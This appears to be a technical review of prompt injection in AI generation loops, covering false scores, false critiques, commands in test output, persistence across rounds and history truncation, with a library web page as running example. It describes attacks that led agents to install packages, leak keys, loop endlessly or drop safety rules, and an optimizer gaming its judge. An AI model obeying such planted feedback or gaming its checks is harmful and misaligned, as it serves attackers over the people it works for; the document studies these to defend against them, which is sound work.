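# Injected Instructions in AI Generation Loops: Persistence, Compounding and the Limits of Truncating History

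## How a generation loop carries its history forward

A generation loop is a system in which an AI model produces an artifact, receives feedback on it and revises it over repeated rounds. Each round consists of an output and the feedback on it. The artifact may be a web page, a program or a translation, and the feedback may come from people, other models or software. Revision needs some memory of earlier rounds, because a reviser without the earlier comments tends to repeat the mistakes those comments corrected. Language models have no such memory of their own, so the program around the model supplies it as text. Anyone who can get a sentence into that text can try to steer the rounds that follow. How much of the text the program carries, and in what form, therefore affects security as well as cost and quality.

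A town library might use a model to maintain the web page announcing its opening hours and events. The library sets the task once. The model writes version 1, members of the public comment on it, the program passes their comments back, and the model writes version 2. This continues for ten rounds. Most commenters want ordinary things, such as larger type or a note on wheelchair access. But in round 2, someone commenting on the layout plants an instruction for the model to add a link to an outside shop and keep it in every later version, although the library never asked for the link.

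### Rebuilding the input every round

A language model takes in a stretch of text and continues it. When the call ends, nothing of the exchange stays in the model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes each turn of a chat as an isolated request to which the application attaches the earlier conversation. Commercial interfaces work this way too. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise requires developers to send Claude the full conversation every time. Both companies now offer to store the conversation on their own servers and rebuild it for the developer. The model still has to process the old text, and OpenAI bills the developer for all of it again.

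The loop is easy to write down. Let s be the system instruction (the developer's standing orders to the model), q the task, yₜ the output in round t and fₜ the feedback on that output. With M for the model and ‖ for joining pieces of text end to end,

yₜ = M(s ‖ q ‖ Hₜ)

where Hₜ is the carried history: everything from earlier rounds that reaches the model in round t, in whatever form. In the plainest design Hₜ is the complete record,

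Hₜ = y₁ ‖ f₁ ‖ y₂ ‖ f₂ ‖ … ‖ yₜ₋₁ ‖ fₜ₋₁

and this policy goes by the name of full history. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built a loop of almost exactly this form, with one model writing both the drafts and the feedback. They first state the revision step with only the latest draft and its feedback in the input, then replace it with the version above, so that the model can learn from past mistakes and avoid repeating them. On a code-optimisation task their average score rose from 22.0 for the first draft to 27.0 after one revision and 28.8 after three. The models were GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the numbers are now history, but the design is still in use.

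Full history grows with every round. If one output and its comments take up L tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), round t carries (t − 1)L tokens of history, and a ten-round loop sends 45L in total. A program that carries at most three rounds of history sends 24L. The context window also sets a hard limit. It is the largest number of tokens that a single request can use for input, reasoning and output together.

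The formula also shows that the model has no record of its own to check Hₜ against. The history is whatever the program sends. Anthropic tells developers that earlier turns attributed to Claude need not have come from Claude.

### Four carriers

The verbatim transcript is the most obvious way for an earlier round to reach the model. Earlier rounds can also reach it through the artifact itself, a summary of older rounds, or long-term memory. Each has its own policy, and programs often combine several.

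Instead of carrying the full transcript forward, a program can use history truncation, which keeps only the last k rounds or a fixed number of recent tokens. If it keeps the last k rounds, Hₜ in the notation above begins at yₜ₋ₖ instead of y₁. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a similar policy in a commercial service. Once the input passes a threshold (100,000 tokens by default), the service clears the oldest results from tools, which are outside programs the model can call, such as a web search. It keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces each cleared result with a placeholder. Claude's own calls to the tools remain in the input unless the developer chooses otherwise. The developer's program still holds the complete record.

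Developers can also cut the transcript themselves, though some models now have restrictions on this. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* sets out a rule that a request fails if the program has altered the messages before a stored block of the model's reasoning, unless the developer agrees to lose that block. Anthropic introduced the rule to stop rivals from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models. Although the rule is unrelated to injection, a designer who wants to build their own cap on the transcript has to account for it.

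The artifact is the easiest carrier of history to overlook. A model has to read a page to revise it, so the latest version goes into the input under any history policy, including the tightest cap. That version includes any changes that earlier comments caused.

Compaction replaces older history with a summary that a model writes. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a scheme in which Claude writes the summary, the developer or a token threshold triggers it, and the most recent turns can stay word for word. Under Anthropic's default prompt for one variant, the summary should cover the task, the current state of the work, discoveries, next steps and anything else worth preserving, such as the user's preferences and any promises made. In Anthropic's example of that variant, a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to two or three thousand. The model therefore has to choose what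 to keep in 2 or 3 per cent of the original length, including whether to keep a planted comment.

Long-term memory is a store outside the conversation that the system writes to and reads from in later sessions. The matching policy is retrieval, which keeps old material out of the input until something calls it up. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a feature that lets Claude keep notes in a directory of files. An automatic instruction tells Claude to check that directory before doing anything else. A system can also combine retrieval with clearing. As the input nears the clearing threshold, Claude receives a warning and can copy important material into memory before the service removes it from the transcript.

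Text can therefore move from one carrier to another, and deleting it from one leaves the others untouched. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that update themselves from experience, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) trace such text from the environment into the prompt, then into memory, and eventually through summaries and workflow rules into outside artifacts. They count an object as part of an agent's state even when it is no longer visible, as long as the agent can reconstruct or reactivate it. That is the right standard for a generation loop because it focuses on what can still reach the model rather than on what the program has deleted.

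### Why a model takes data for a command

An injected instruction is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as a command, and the attack that inserts it is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre traces the problem to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt and then rely on a boundary between the two. Current models "do not enforce a security boundary" there. In SQL injection, an older attack, an attacker's input to a database runs as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the database its commands and data separately, but a language model receives both as one stream of text.

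Injection attacks are usually classified by point of entry. *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's input into the user's prompt, external data, fixed knowledge and stored interaction history, and classifies attacks by the part that the attacker alters. Direct injection alters the user's prompt, indirect injection alters external data, such as a web page that the agent reads, and memory injection alters the stored history. The library's commenter is attempting an indirect injection, since the library set the task and the comment arrives from outside. But a loop soon blurs the classification, because the program copies external data from round 2 into the interaction history for round 3. The attacker's text therefore enters the stored history without the attacker needing access to the store.

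Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each stretch of text in a tag that gives its role, such as system, user, model or tool, and training models to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags work. They placed identical passages inside different tags and trained simple classifiers, which they call role probes, to recognise from a model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. They then applied the probes to a real conversation. In one open model, style overrode the tag. The probes gave text that sounded like the model's own reasoning, but was inside user tags, an 85 per cent probability of being reasoning and a 2 per cent probability of being user text.

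Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probes measured the least confusion to 70 per cent where they measured the most. A second test makes it less likely that something else explains this correlation. When the researchers reworded texts that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

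Figures like these are attack success rates, the share of trials in which a particular attack on a particular model achieves the attacker's goal. When Ye and colleagues hid ordinary injections in a web page, the injections succeeded 0–2 per cent of the time against most models and 26 per cent of the time against one. An attack with the same goal, but built to exploit role confusion, succeeded 56–70 per cent of the time. The models date from 2025, so the levels may well have shifted since, but the gap between the two attacks is still a reason not to treat a low rate as a property of the model alone. In a loop, the rate can also differ between rounds, so a reported rate needs to specify the round. If the library ran its process 100 times and the shop link appeared in version 3 in 40 runs but in version 10 in only 25, the rate would be 40 per cent at version 3 and 25 per cent at version 10.

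Revision loops have a further difficulty that an agent that only reads web pages does not share. Ye and colleagues describe the intended rule for tool output as text to incorporate and never to obey. Feedback cannot follow that rule, because good feedback largely consists of telling the model what to do. Madaan and colleagues prompted their model for specific, "actionable" feedback. On a task of rewriting text with the opposite sentiment, the score dropped from 43.2 to 31.2 when the feedback was generic, and to zero without any. The library's model should act on the comment that asks for larger type and ignore the one that asks for the link, although both are phrased as instructions. The difference is whether the commenter has the authority to make the request, which cannot be determined from the wording.

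### Who can write into the feedback channel

The feedback channel is any route by which comments, scores, test results or tool outputs return to the model. *LLMRefine* (2023), which describes a loop for improving generated text, notes that feedback can be a number, a yes or no, or free text. The form matters because free text has room for an instruction and a bare score does not.

Users write free text directly, and anyone can do so through a public comment form. Appointed reviewers deserve more trust, but they may paste in other people's text. An automated judge is usually another language model, and its written verdict can repeat words from the artifact, including planted ones.

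Software also writes into the feedback channel. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, includes methods that return compiler errors and test results to the model as feedback on its code. A test log can contain any string printed by the tested code or a package it depends on. If the loop lets the model check facts online, every page it fetches also adds a stranger's text to the round. A designer who considers only the reviewers will overlook most of these sources.

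### The library page in round 7

By round 7, the model has written six versions of the library's page, and the public has commented on each. The table compares what the model receives when the program keeps everything with what it receives when k = 3.

| Part of the input in round 7 | Full history | Three-round cap |
|---|---|---|
| System instruction and task | Present | Present |
| Versions 1 to 3 and the comments on them | Present, word for word | Absent |
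| The planted comment from round 2 | Present, word for word | Absent, unless later text repeats it |
| Versions 4 to 6 and the comments on them | Present, word for word | Present, word for word |
| The shop link, if the model added it in version 3 and kept it | Present in versions 3 to 6 | Present in versions 4 to 6 |

Under full history, the planted comment is now in the model's input for the fifth time, and it will still be there in rounds 8, 9 and 10. A cap is attractive because it removes the comment. Under the cap, feedback from round j reaches the model only in rounds j + 1 to j + k, so this comment was in the input in rounds 3, 4 and 5 and then dropped out.

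The versions written during those rounds stay in the input longer than the planted comment does. In round 7, the input still includes versions 4 and 5, which the model wrote while the comment was in its input. Round 9 is the first round in which the three-round window contains only versions written after the comment had gone. But the oldest of these is version 6, which the model made by revising version 5. If the link was in version 5 and nobody objected, it is probably in version 6 too, as an ordinary line of the page with nothing to show which comment it came from.

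## How instructions enter through feedback

The shop link reached the library's page through the comment process the library had set up to improve the page. Useful comments are themselves instructions, so a filter that removed every instruction would block the revisions along with the attack. The attacker's job is also easier than in most injections, because the planted request only has to pass for part of the model's task rather than pull the model away from it.

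Hostile feedback can be a false score, a false critique or a command hidden in the output of a test or tool. If the library let visitors rate each version, an attacker could give five stars to every version with the shop link. A false critique might claim that the page is incomplete without a list of suppliers. If the library ran a program to check the page for broken links, whoever controlled that program could add a line to its report telling the model what to insert. A reviewer has almost nothing to inspect in a score, and may have to find one bad line in a test log many pages long.

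### False scores

A series of scores can steer a generation loop, even though a score by itself cannot contain an instruction. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* on prompt optimizers, which are generation loops that produce a system instruction. In each round, one model answers a batch of queries under the current instruction, a scorer rates the answers, and an optimizer model rewrites the instruction based on the scores. A corrupted instruction affects every later conversation that uses it.

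The main experiments used the TextGrad optimizer, with GPT-4.1 both answering the queries and rewriting the instruction. The starting instruction was only to be a helpful assistant. Each run had 50 steps of ten queries. The queries came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with 100 for training and 300 for testing. The attack success rate was the share of test requests that received a harmful answer. The attacker had no access to the model's weights or the optimizer's code.

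| What the optimizer received | Rate at the start | Highest rate in the run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries, helpfulness score | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Harmful queries, score from a different reward model | 0.08 | 0.24 | +0.16 |
| Harmful queries, correctness score | 0.08 | 0.27 | +0.18 |
| Harmfulness score in place of helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.54 | +0.48 |
| The same, with an optimizer called Trace | 0.08 | 0.53 | +0.45 |
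| Fake feedback inside the queries | 0.07 | 0.30 | +0.23 |
| Fake feedback, correctness score | 0.08 | 0.56 | +0.48 |
| Fake feedback, with 90 per cent mostly benign queries | 0.08 | 0.18 | +0.10 |
| Fake feedback, with query boundaries marked | 0.07 | 0.15 | +0.07 |

Harmful queries on their own made the system slightly safer. After the first batch, the optimizer rewrote the instruction to put safety first, although its only stated goal was helpfulness. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the helpfulness score also rewarded harmless answers, so they tried two scorers that separate helpfulness from safety more strictly. With these scorers, the same queries raised the attack success rate by 0.16 and 0.18, even though no one had tampered with the scores. The robustness in the first row therefore came largely from the choice of scorer.

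Replacing the score with a measure of harmfulness had a larger effect than any other tampering with it. The optimizer's written orders were still to improve helpfulness, but it produced instructions based on the harmfulness scores instead, including one for the model to ignore its safety rules.

An attacker can achieve some of this effect without touching the scorer. In the fake-feedback attack, each query includes a fake score, high where a harmful answer is likely and low where it is not. The optimizer reads queries, answers and real scores together as one text, so it can mistake the fake scores for real ones. The attack raised the rate by 0.23, and by 0.48 when the real scorer measured correctness, which matches the effect of controlling the score outright. When the researchers marked where each query began and ended, the increase fell to 0.07, but the peak was still about twice the starting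 rate. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that tags do not reliably determine which role a model assigns to a passage.

The last column of the table needs careful reading. With ASRₜ for the attack success rate after step t, the measure is

ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR₅₀) − ASR₀

Zhao and colleagues took the maximum because there is no standard number of steps, and a developer might stop at the worst one. The measure therefore describes the worst instruction in a run, not necessarily the last. A run that spiked at step 12 and then recovered would get the same value as a run that ended at an equally high peak.

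Taking a maximum also pushes the result upwards, since the largest of 50 noisy readings will exceed a typical one. If the true rate stayed at 0.07 and every step used 300 fresh test items, chance alone would put the maximum roughly 0.03 above the start. That is nearly half of the +0.07 that remained after the defence, but a small part of +0.23 or +0.48. The same bias makes the −0.02 more convincing, because every rewritten instruction must have done better than the original. A high peak also does not imply a steady climb. Under the fake-feedback attack, the rate rose in only 44 per cent of steps, compared with 49 per cent for harmful queries alone.

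Developers may struggle to notice such an attack. For privacy reasons, a company that optimizes on customer traffic may see only overall results, not individual queries. The fake-feedback attack lowered the average helpfulness score only from 0.61 to 0.57. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing several independent scorers and flagging large disagreements, but did not test this.

A wrong score can do damage even without an attacker. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running prompt optimizers for contract review and code assessment. In one case, a corrupted label led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules so that its answers would match the label. In another, the optimizer replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The program could no longer read the judge's replies, so it recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 each time. By chance,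 those ratings were closer to the human scores, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, and the program promoted the placeholder. This is one engineer's field report on test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it shows that such failures happen in working systems but not how often.

### False critiques

A reviewer can read a written critique, but a false one can look like a demanding editor's. Some loops run until the model judges the work complete. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked that judgement by planting false assessments in material that an agent retrieves, such as web pages, to make a finished task look unfinished. Their ten strategies included invented progress figures, praise for carrying on and demands for endless checking.

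The researchers ran eight models as agents on 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, with simulated tools. Each model ran every combination of task and strategy five times. On average, an agent under attack took 2.33 times as many steps as it otherwise would. In the main results table, model averages ranged from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o-mini, although the paper's text describes Gemini-3-Pro as the most resistant.

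An automated attacker first probed each model for weaknesses, then tailored its text to the model and the task. It raised the average to 3.57 and the maximum to 25. Its attack success rate was 86.3 per cent, but by a lenient measure. An attack counted as successful if the agent took more than twice its normal number of steps at least once in 20 episodes per task, with up to three attempts in each episode. After five episodes, the rate was 79 per cent.

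Tasks with a checkable answer were less affected. A false appeal to authority multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but only by 1.68 on mathematics. A web page has no such answer, since it can always be improved. If the library let the model decide when its page was finished, a commenter could keep the loop running. The library fixed the number of rounds at ten, so false critiques cannot add rounds, though they can still waste them.

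Criticism can also overcome a model's refusal. *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026) reports that a single turn of hostile feedback was enough to get past the safeguards even of models that had resisted the original attack.

### Commands in test output

Developers expect test results to be factual, which makes them a good place to hide a command. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, studied coding agents whose work depends on a component that someone else controls. They built a small to-do-list application in four programming languages and asked an agent to repair a failing test. The attacker controlled the application's backend, whose error messages the agent had to read. These messages gave a plausible cause for the failure and presented the attacker's demand as a step in the repair.

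Fu and colleagues ran ten attacks on five models in all four languages, with 15 trials of each combination. A trial counted as a success only if the agent carried out the demand, for example by installing a chosen package or sending a dummy key to a mock address. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8 per cent). The success rate was lowest for GPT-5.4-mini, at 86.3 per cent, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 99.0 per cent.

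A second experiment kept the wording the same and varied only whether it appeared in a project document, in a log from the running program, or in the error message that answered the agent's own request. The task directed the agent to that location each time, so the text was always in its input.

| Where the identical text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
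| Log from the running program | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Error message answering the agent's request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each figure rests on only 45 trials, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance. They are the strongest evidence that feedback is a distinct route for injected instructions, because neither the attacker's words nor the goal changed between rows. A model that resists injections in documents may still follow the same text when it comes back as a test result.

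Commercial coding agents resisted the attacks better. On the Python version, the attack success rate for GPT-5.4-mini fell from 84.7 per cent in the research set-up to 61.3 per cent in OpenAI's Codex, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.0 per cent to 58.7 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code. Two of the ten attacks never succeeded in either product. But when the researchers reworded the three most strongly suppressed attacks without changing their goals, the attacks succeeded in 33 to 73 per cent of trials. The products had therefore been reacting at least partly to the attacks' wording, not just to the actions they requested.

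These rates come from a toy application and from agents that could act without human approval. Four of the five models date from 2025. Fu and colleagues do not claim that the rates would be the same in production.

One of the ten attacks had the same aim as LoopTrap. The backend instructed the agent to expect a series of failures and keep retrying until it reached a set number of attempts. With that number set at 100, all five models made all 100 attempts when the attack succeeded. They used 12 million tokens on average, compared with about 6,000 for the ordinary task. The set-up lacked a step limit, the simplest protection against this attack.

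An attacker who controls a live component has a further advantage over the library's commenter because the component can resend its message whenever the agent calls it. The attack therefore does not depend on anything the program carries forward. The attack can also spread to other agents. In another test, the first agent wrote the instruction into a new test interface, and a fresh agent with no access to the earlier conversation ran that interface and followed the instruction. The chain continued through all five agents in the sequence with each of the three models tested.

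### Injections on the open web

Outside the laboratory, injections are rare and mostly ineffective. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Among 1.2 billion addresses, it confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The true number must be higher, because the search relied on 3,963 known phrases and would have missed disguised or non-English text. Adding data from two other sources that scan for servers connected to the internet brought the total to 15,387.

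Site operators wrote most of the injections in Common Crawl. Only 220, or 1.8 per cent, came from users through channels such as forum or blog comments. The library's attacker used this kind of channel.

The researchers took 100 of the injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6 per cent). The rate was highest, at 3.9 per cent, when the model received plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. For small models given plain text, it reached 8 per cent. The rate was 0.2 per cent for the raw server response, but a quarter of those runs failed, often because the input was too long, so the low rate is weak evidence of resistance. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

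The gap between 1.6 per cent and the 94.8 per cent in Fu and colleagues' experiments reflects differences in the tasks, the models and the injected text. Summarising a text gives a model no reason to act on it. Nearly all the web injections tried to replace the model's task with an unrelated one, and a few dozen templates accounted for 95 per cent of them, whereas Fu and colleagues wrote each message to fit the failure that the agent was trying to fix.

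For the library, the web figures suggest that an ordinary comment is very unlikely to contain an injection. They do not measure the risk from someone who knows that a model reads the comments and tailors a comment to the page.

### Hostile comments and unwelcome ones

Many of the injections on the web were not attacks in the usual sense. Khodayari and colleagues classed 4,093 as attempts to protect personal or copyrighted material from automated reuse and 3,096 as attempts to detect AI visitors, with some overlap between the categories. For example, a writer might tell crawlers not to train on her biography. The crawler's operator may dislike this instruction, and its form closely resembles that of an attack, but it concerns her own material.

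The library faces the same difficulty. A local bookseller might openly ask for a link to his shop beside the listing for an author's visit. The library may well refuse, but the bookseller has done nothing wrong by asking, and his comment could match the attacker's almost word for word.

Rules about which actions to allow do not solve this. When Fu and colleagues added a strict security policy to the agents' instructions, the attack success rate fell to 6.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.3 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini, but the two models completed only 60.7 and 20.7 per cent of matching legitimate requests. With a general warning that feedback might be unsafe, they completed 100 and 88.7 per cent of the legitimate requests, but attacks succeeded 94.7 and 66.0 per cent of the time. The same file operation can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it, so a rule based only on the operation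 will block some legitimate requests and allow some attacks.

The authority of the source is a better test. Fu and colleagues distinguish between the authority to report a problem and the authority to order an action. A backend may report that a request failed, but it has no authority over the files or keys on another developer's machine. Similarly, any reader can tell the library that the type is too small or suggest a link, but only the library can decide to send its visitors to a shop or require that a link stay in every later version. By this standard, the bookseller's comment is a suggestion for the library to consider, while the planted comment is an order that its writer has no authority to give.

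Models do not apply this test reliably on their own. In the legal tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a test platform for AI agents, agents followed a planted "partner directive" in a case file just as they would a real one. These attacks succeeded 3.6 times as often as comparable attacks through web pages in finance tasks, which succeeded 18 per cent of the time. *DTap* attributes the difference to agents giving less weight to a web page than to a firm's own notes. The legal and finance tasks differ in other ways, but the explanation fits the identical-text experiment in *CARI*. In both cases, the agents gave text weight based on where it appeared, even when an attacker had written it.

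Some comments cannot be judged by the commenter's authority alone. A reader may properly comment that the library closes at six on Fridays, but the statement could be true, mistaken or malicious. The library can check the closing time before changing the page, whatever the commenter's intent. It still needs to know that the claim came from the public and not from its own staff, so the program has to record the source of each comment when it arrives.

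## What it means for an injected instruction to persist

If the library records where each comment came from, it can also check how long the planted one kept affecting the page. An injected instruction persists if it still affects the output in rounds after it arrived. In a generation loop, feedback follows the output, so a comment left in round 2 can affect version 3 at the earliest. Any effect on version 3 already counts as persistence under this definition, so a useful claim of persistence has to say how many rounds later the instruction still had an effect.

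The claim also needs a comparison, because the bookseller's open request might have put the same link on the page. Suppose the library ran its loop many times with the planted comment in round 2, and as many times with a harmless comment in its place. Let a(d) be the share of the first set of runs in which the link is on the page d rounds later, and b(d) the same share for the second set. Persistence at a lag of d rounds is then

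D(d) = a(d) − b(d)

If the link appeared in 40 per cent of attacked runs at version 3 and 25 per cent at version 10, and in 2 per cent of clean runs at both versions, D(1) would be 38 percentage points and D(8) would be 23. The instruction would have persisted to the end, but with less effect. If D grew from round to round, that would be compounding, which is a separate claim from persistence.

Published definitions of persistence differ. *From Storage to Steering* (2026), which studies agents with memory, counts an attack as persistent if it still works after k unrelated user requests with no further injection. Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, where the model must have lost access to the hostile input and still respond differently than it does after a clean input. If the full history is kept, the library's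 comment could meet the looser definition but not the stricter one, because the comment never leaves the input.

### Four reasons an effect can last

A value of D shows that the effect lasted but not why. The library can test for each of the four possible reasons in round 7 by changing what the model receives.

| Case | Test in round 7 |
|---|---|
| The text is still in view | Search the model's input for the comment |
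| The model still acts on the text | Leave the comment in, delete the link from every version in the input, and see whether the link returns in version 7 |
| The effect is fixed in the artifact | Delete the comment, leave the link in, and see whether version 7 keeps it |
| The source is read again | Delete both, let the loop run on, and see whether the comment comes back |

The cases can overlap, and the model's output varies, so each test needs many runs. Under full history, the search will certainly find the comment, even if the model has ignored it since version 4, so using the search alone could overestimate the attack. Under a three-round cap, the search will normally find nothing, even if the link is on the page permanently, so using it alone could miss the attack.

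*MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with long-term memory, records separately whether an agent saw an instruction, stored it and later acted on it. Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish stored state from its influence on later behaviour.

### Text in view, and text acted on

An injection often has no effect even when the model can read it. In web-page tests by Khodayari and colleagues, closed commercial models followed the injection in only 5 of 800 trials, though they pointed it out in a quarter of all trials. In each trial, however, the model read the page only once, and a model's response to the same text can change as a conversation goes on.

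Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, followed four types of injection over 20 turns. Factual injections asserted something false, such as a wrong location for a famous landmark. Preference injections set a standing bias, for example towards one programming language. Instruction injections told the model to relax a safety or privacy rule, and persona injections gave it a manner of speaking. Wang injected each at turn 0, continued with unrelated messages, and at eight later points asked a question likely to bring out the injected behaviour. A second model judged the answers.

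The test covered GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5-coder, a small open model for programming. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each model showed the injected behaviour at turn 0 and turn 20. The two Qwen models had identical results.

| Injection | Each Qwen2.5-coder model | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0, then 5 | 0, then 0 |
| Preference | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 |
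| Persona | 5, then 0 | 3, then 5 |
| Instruction | 0, then 0 | 0, then 5 |

Only the preference injections behaved alike in all the models. The false facts took hold in the Qwen models and never in GPT-4o-mini, while the instructions did the reverse. The persona faded in the Qwen models and became more consistent in GPT-4o-mini. In three of the twelve combinations of model and injection, the behaviour was absent at turn 0 and present in every run at turn 20, so a test at the moment of injection would have recorded those three as failed attacks. (Wang reports four such combinations, but the counts show three.)

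Five runs per cell is a very small sample. Five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57 per cent, and none out of five with a rate as high as 43 per cent. A jump from none to five is still hard to attribute to chance, but there are too few runs to estimate a reliable rate or a speed of decay, and Wang does not try to fit one. The opposite patterns also come from only two model families. A ten-turn test on a third, Llama-3.1-8B, with ten runs per cell, produced a different pattern. Preferences and instructions persisted in all ten runs, the persona fell from nine runs to one, and the model never adopted the false facts. All four models date from 2024.

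Wang suggests that a model can check a false claim about a landmark against what it learned in training, whereas nothing it knows contradicts a preference. The Qwen results do not fit this explanation, so at best it describes some models. Even where it holds, a model has probably never learned when this library closes on Fridays, so it would be no more likely to reject a false closing time than a preference.

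Measured persistence also depends on the detector. A keyword search had an 83 per cent false-positive rate on the factual tests, because a model that corrects a false claim usually repeats it. If the library searched each version for the shop's name, it would also count a version that told visitors the library had no connection with the shop.

Wang's procedure had no step for removing the injected text, so the persona apparently faded in the Qwen models while the text was still in view. A larger experiment measured this kind of fading and compared it with what happens when an agent stores the text elsewhere. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, studied what they call sleeper attacks, in which hostile content enters an agent's state during one user request and takes effect during a later, ordinary one. They call each request, with everything the agent does to answer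 it, an interaction. If U(hₜ) is 1 when the attacker achieves the goal in interaction t and 0 otherwise, a successful sleeper attack has

U(hₜ) = 0 and U(hₜ₊ₖ) = 1

where k is the distance between planting and trigger. The content could stay in the session context (the ordinary conversation history), in a memory that the agent wrote to and retrieved from, or in a skill, a reusable procedure that the agent updates and consults for similar tasks. The tools were simulated. The researchers varied the distance from 1 to 20 interactions, with these attack success rates at the two ends:

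| Where the content stayed | Distance of 1 | Distance of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Session context | 62.7% (94 of 150) | 40.7% (61 of 150) |
| Memory | 49.3% (74 of 150) | 42.7% (61 of 143) |
| Skills | 68.5% (100 of 146) | 63.1% (94 of 149) |

The drop for session context is too large to be chance, though the smaller drops for memory and skills could easily be due to chance. In the session condition, the hostile content stayed in the conversation history, so the model acted on it less often even though it could still read it. Even so, the effect fell by only about a third over 19 more interactions. By the end, the effect was barely stronger for memory, often thought of as more durable, than for session context. It was clearly stronger only for skills.

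This sweep covered one model, Qwen3.5-Plus, and one type of attack, in which the agent later uses planted false information, such as a wrong product number, in a task the user did request. It does not show how fast a planted instruction fades. In the main benchmark, which used seven models and a trigger in the very next interaction, false information in session context succeeded 68.9 per cent of the time on average and planted instructions 27.0 per cent, so the two may well fade at different rates.

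Li and colleagues also found that an agent's resistance to a planted instruction when it arrived did not predict its resistance later. Planted instructions succeeded in 8.8 per cent of cases when they had to work within the same interaction, but in 39.2 per cent when the agent had saved them as skills. In a test on two models with 50 cases per condition, incidental details in the later request raised the success rate from 12 per cent to between 64 and 88 per cent, even though the user's task and the planted instruction stayed the same. So if the link is missing from version 7, the comment may be inactive only because nothing in round 6's feedback triggered it.

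### Effects fixed in the artifact

The link can outlast the comment because the model makes each version by revising the previous one. The most detailed evidence on this mechanism concerns plans rather than web pages. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 112 tasks, such as judging whether a financial product suits an investor. The attacker used one piece of material, such as the product description, to push the agent's first plan in a chosen direction. In each round, the agent acted on its plan, received untampered results from its tools and revised the plan. The tools held evidence against the attacker's direction. The researchers ran three existing attacks on GPT-5.1 in four loop designs, including the Self-Refine loop of Madaan and colleagues.

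They measured how much each round of feedback corrected. If Nₜ adversarial directions are still active at the start of round t and the round removes Mₜ of them, the mitigation rate is

ρₜ = Mₜ / Nₜ

The rate was 46.00 per cent in the first round, 12.81 per cent in the second and 7.08 per cent in the third. Of every 100 directions, 54 survived the first round, 47 the second and 44 the third, which agrees with the final attack success rate of 43.5 per cent.

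The three mitigation rates do not establish that feedback becomes less effective after the first round. The first round removes the directions that are easiest to remove, leaving the harder ones for later rounds. This survivor bias could produce the whole pattern alone. Suppose 46 directions in 100 were easy, with a 92 per cent chance of removal in any round, and the other 54 were hard, with a 7 per cent chance. Feedback would then be equally effective on any given direction in every round, yet the mitigation rates would be 46, 13 and 8 per cent, almost exactly as observed.

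Zang and colleagues intervened in single rounds to separate the two explanations. In one intervention, which they call suppression, they forced the attacker's direction to stay in the plan through a chosen round, then let the later rounds proceed normally. If the rounds were equally effective and only the cases differed, disabling any one of the three would raise the final success rate by the same amount, about 3.5 points in the example above. The actual increases were 29.9 points for the first round, 9.0 for the second and 3.8 for the third. The rounds therefore differ in effectiveness by far more than survivor bias can explain.

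Survivor bias may still play some part. An increase of 29.9 points puts the final rate at about 73 per cent, so the second and third rounds together removed about 27 per cent of directions when they also received the easy cases. They normally remove about 19 per cent of what reaches them. Besides skipping a round, suppression leaves the attacker's direction in a plan that seems to have passed a review, which could make the direction harder to remove afterwards.

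The opposite intervention replaced the plan with a corrected one. Doing this in the first round lowered the final attack success rate by 13.7 percentage points, more than doing it in later rounds, but about 30 per cent of attacks still succeeded. The attacker's material was part of the task, so the agent could presumably read it again and return to the attacker's direction. As in the library's second test, the artifact was repaired but the text stayed in view, and the effect returned.

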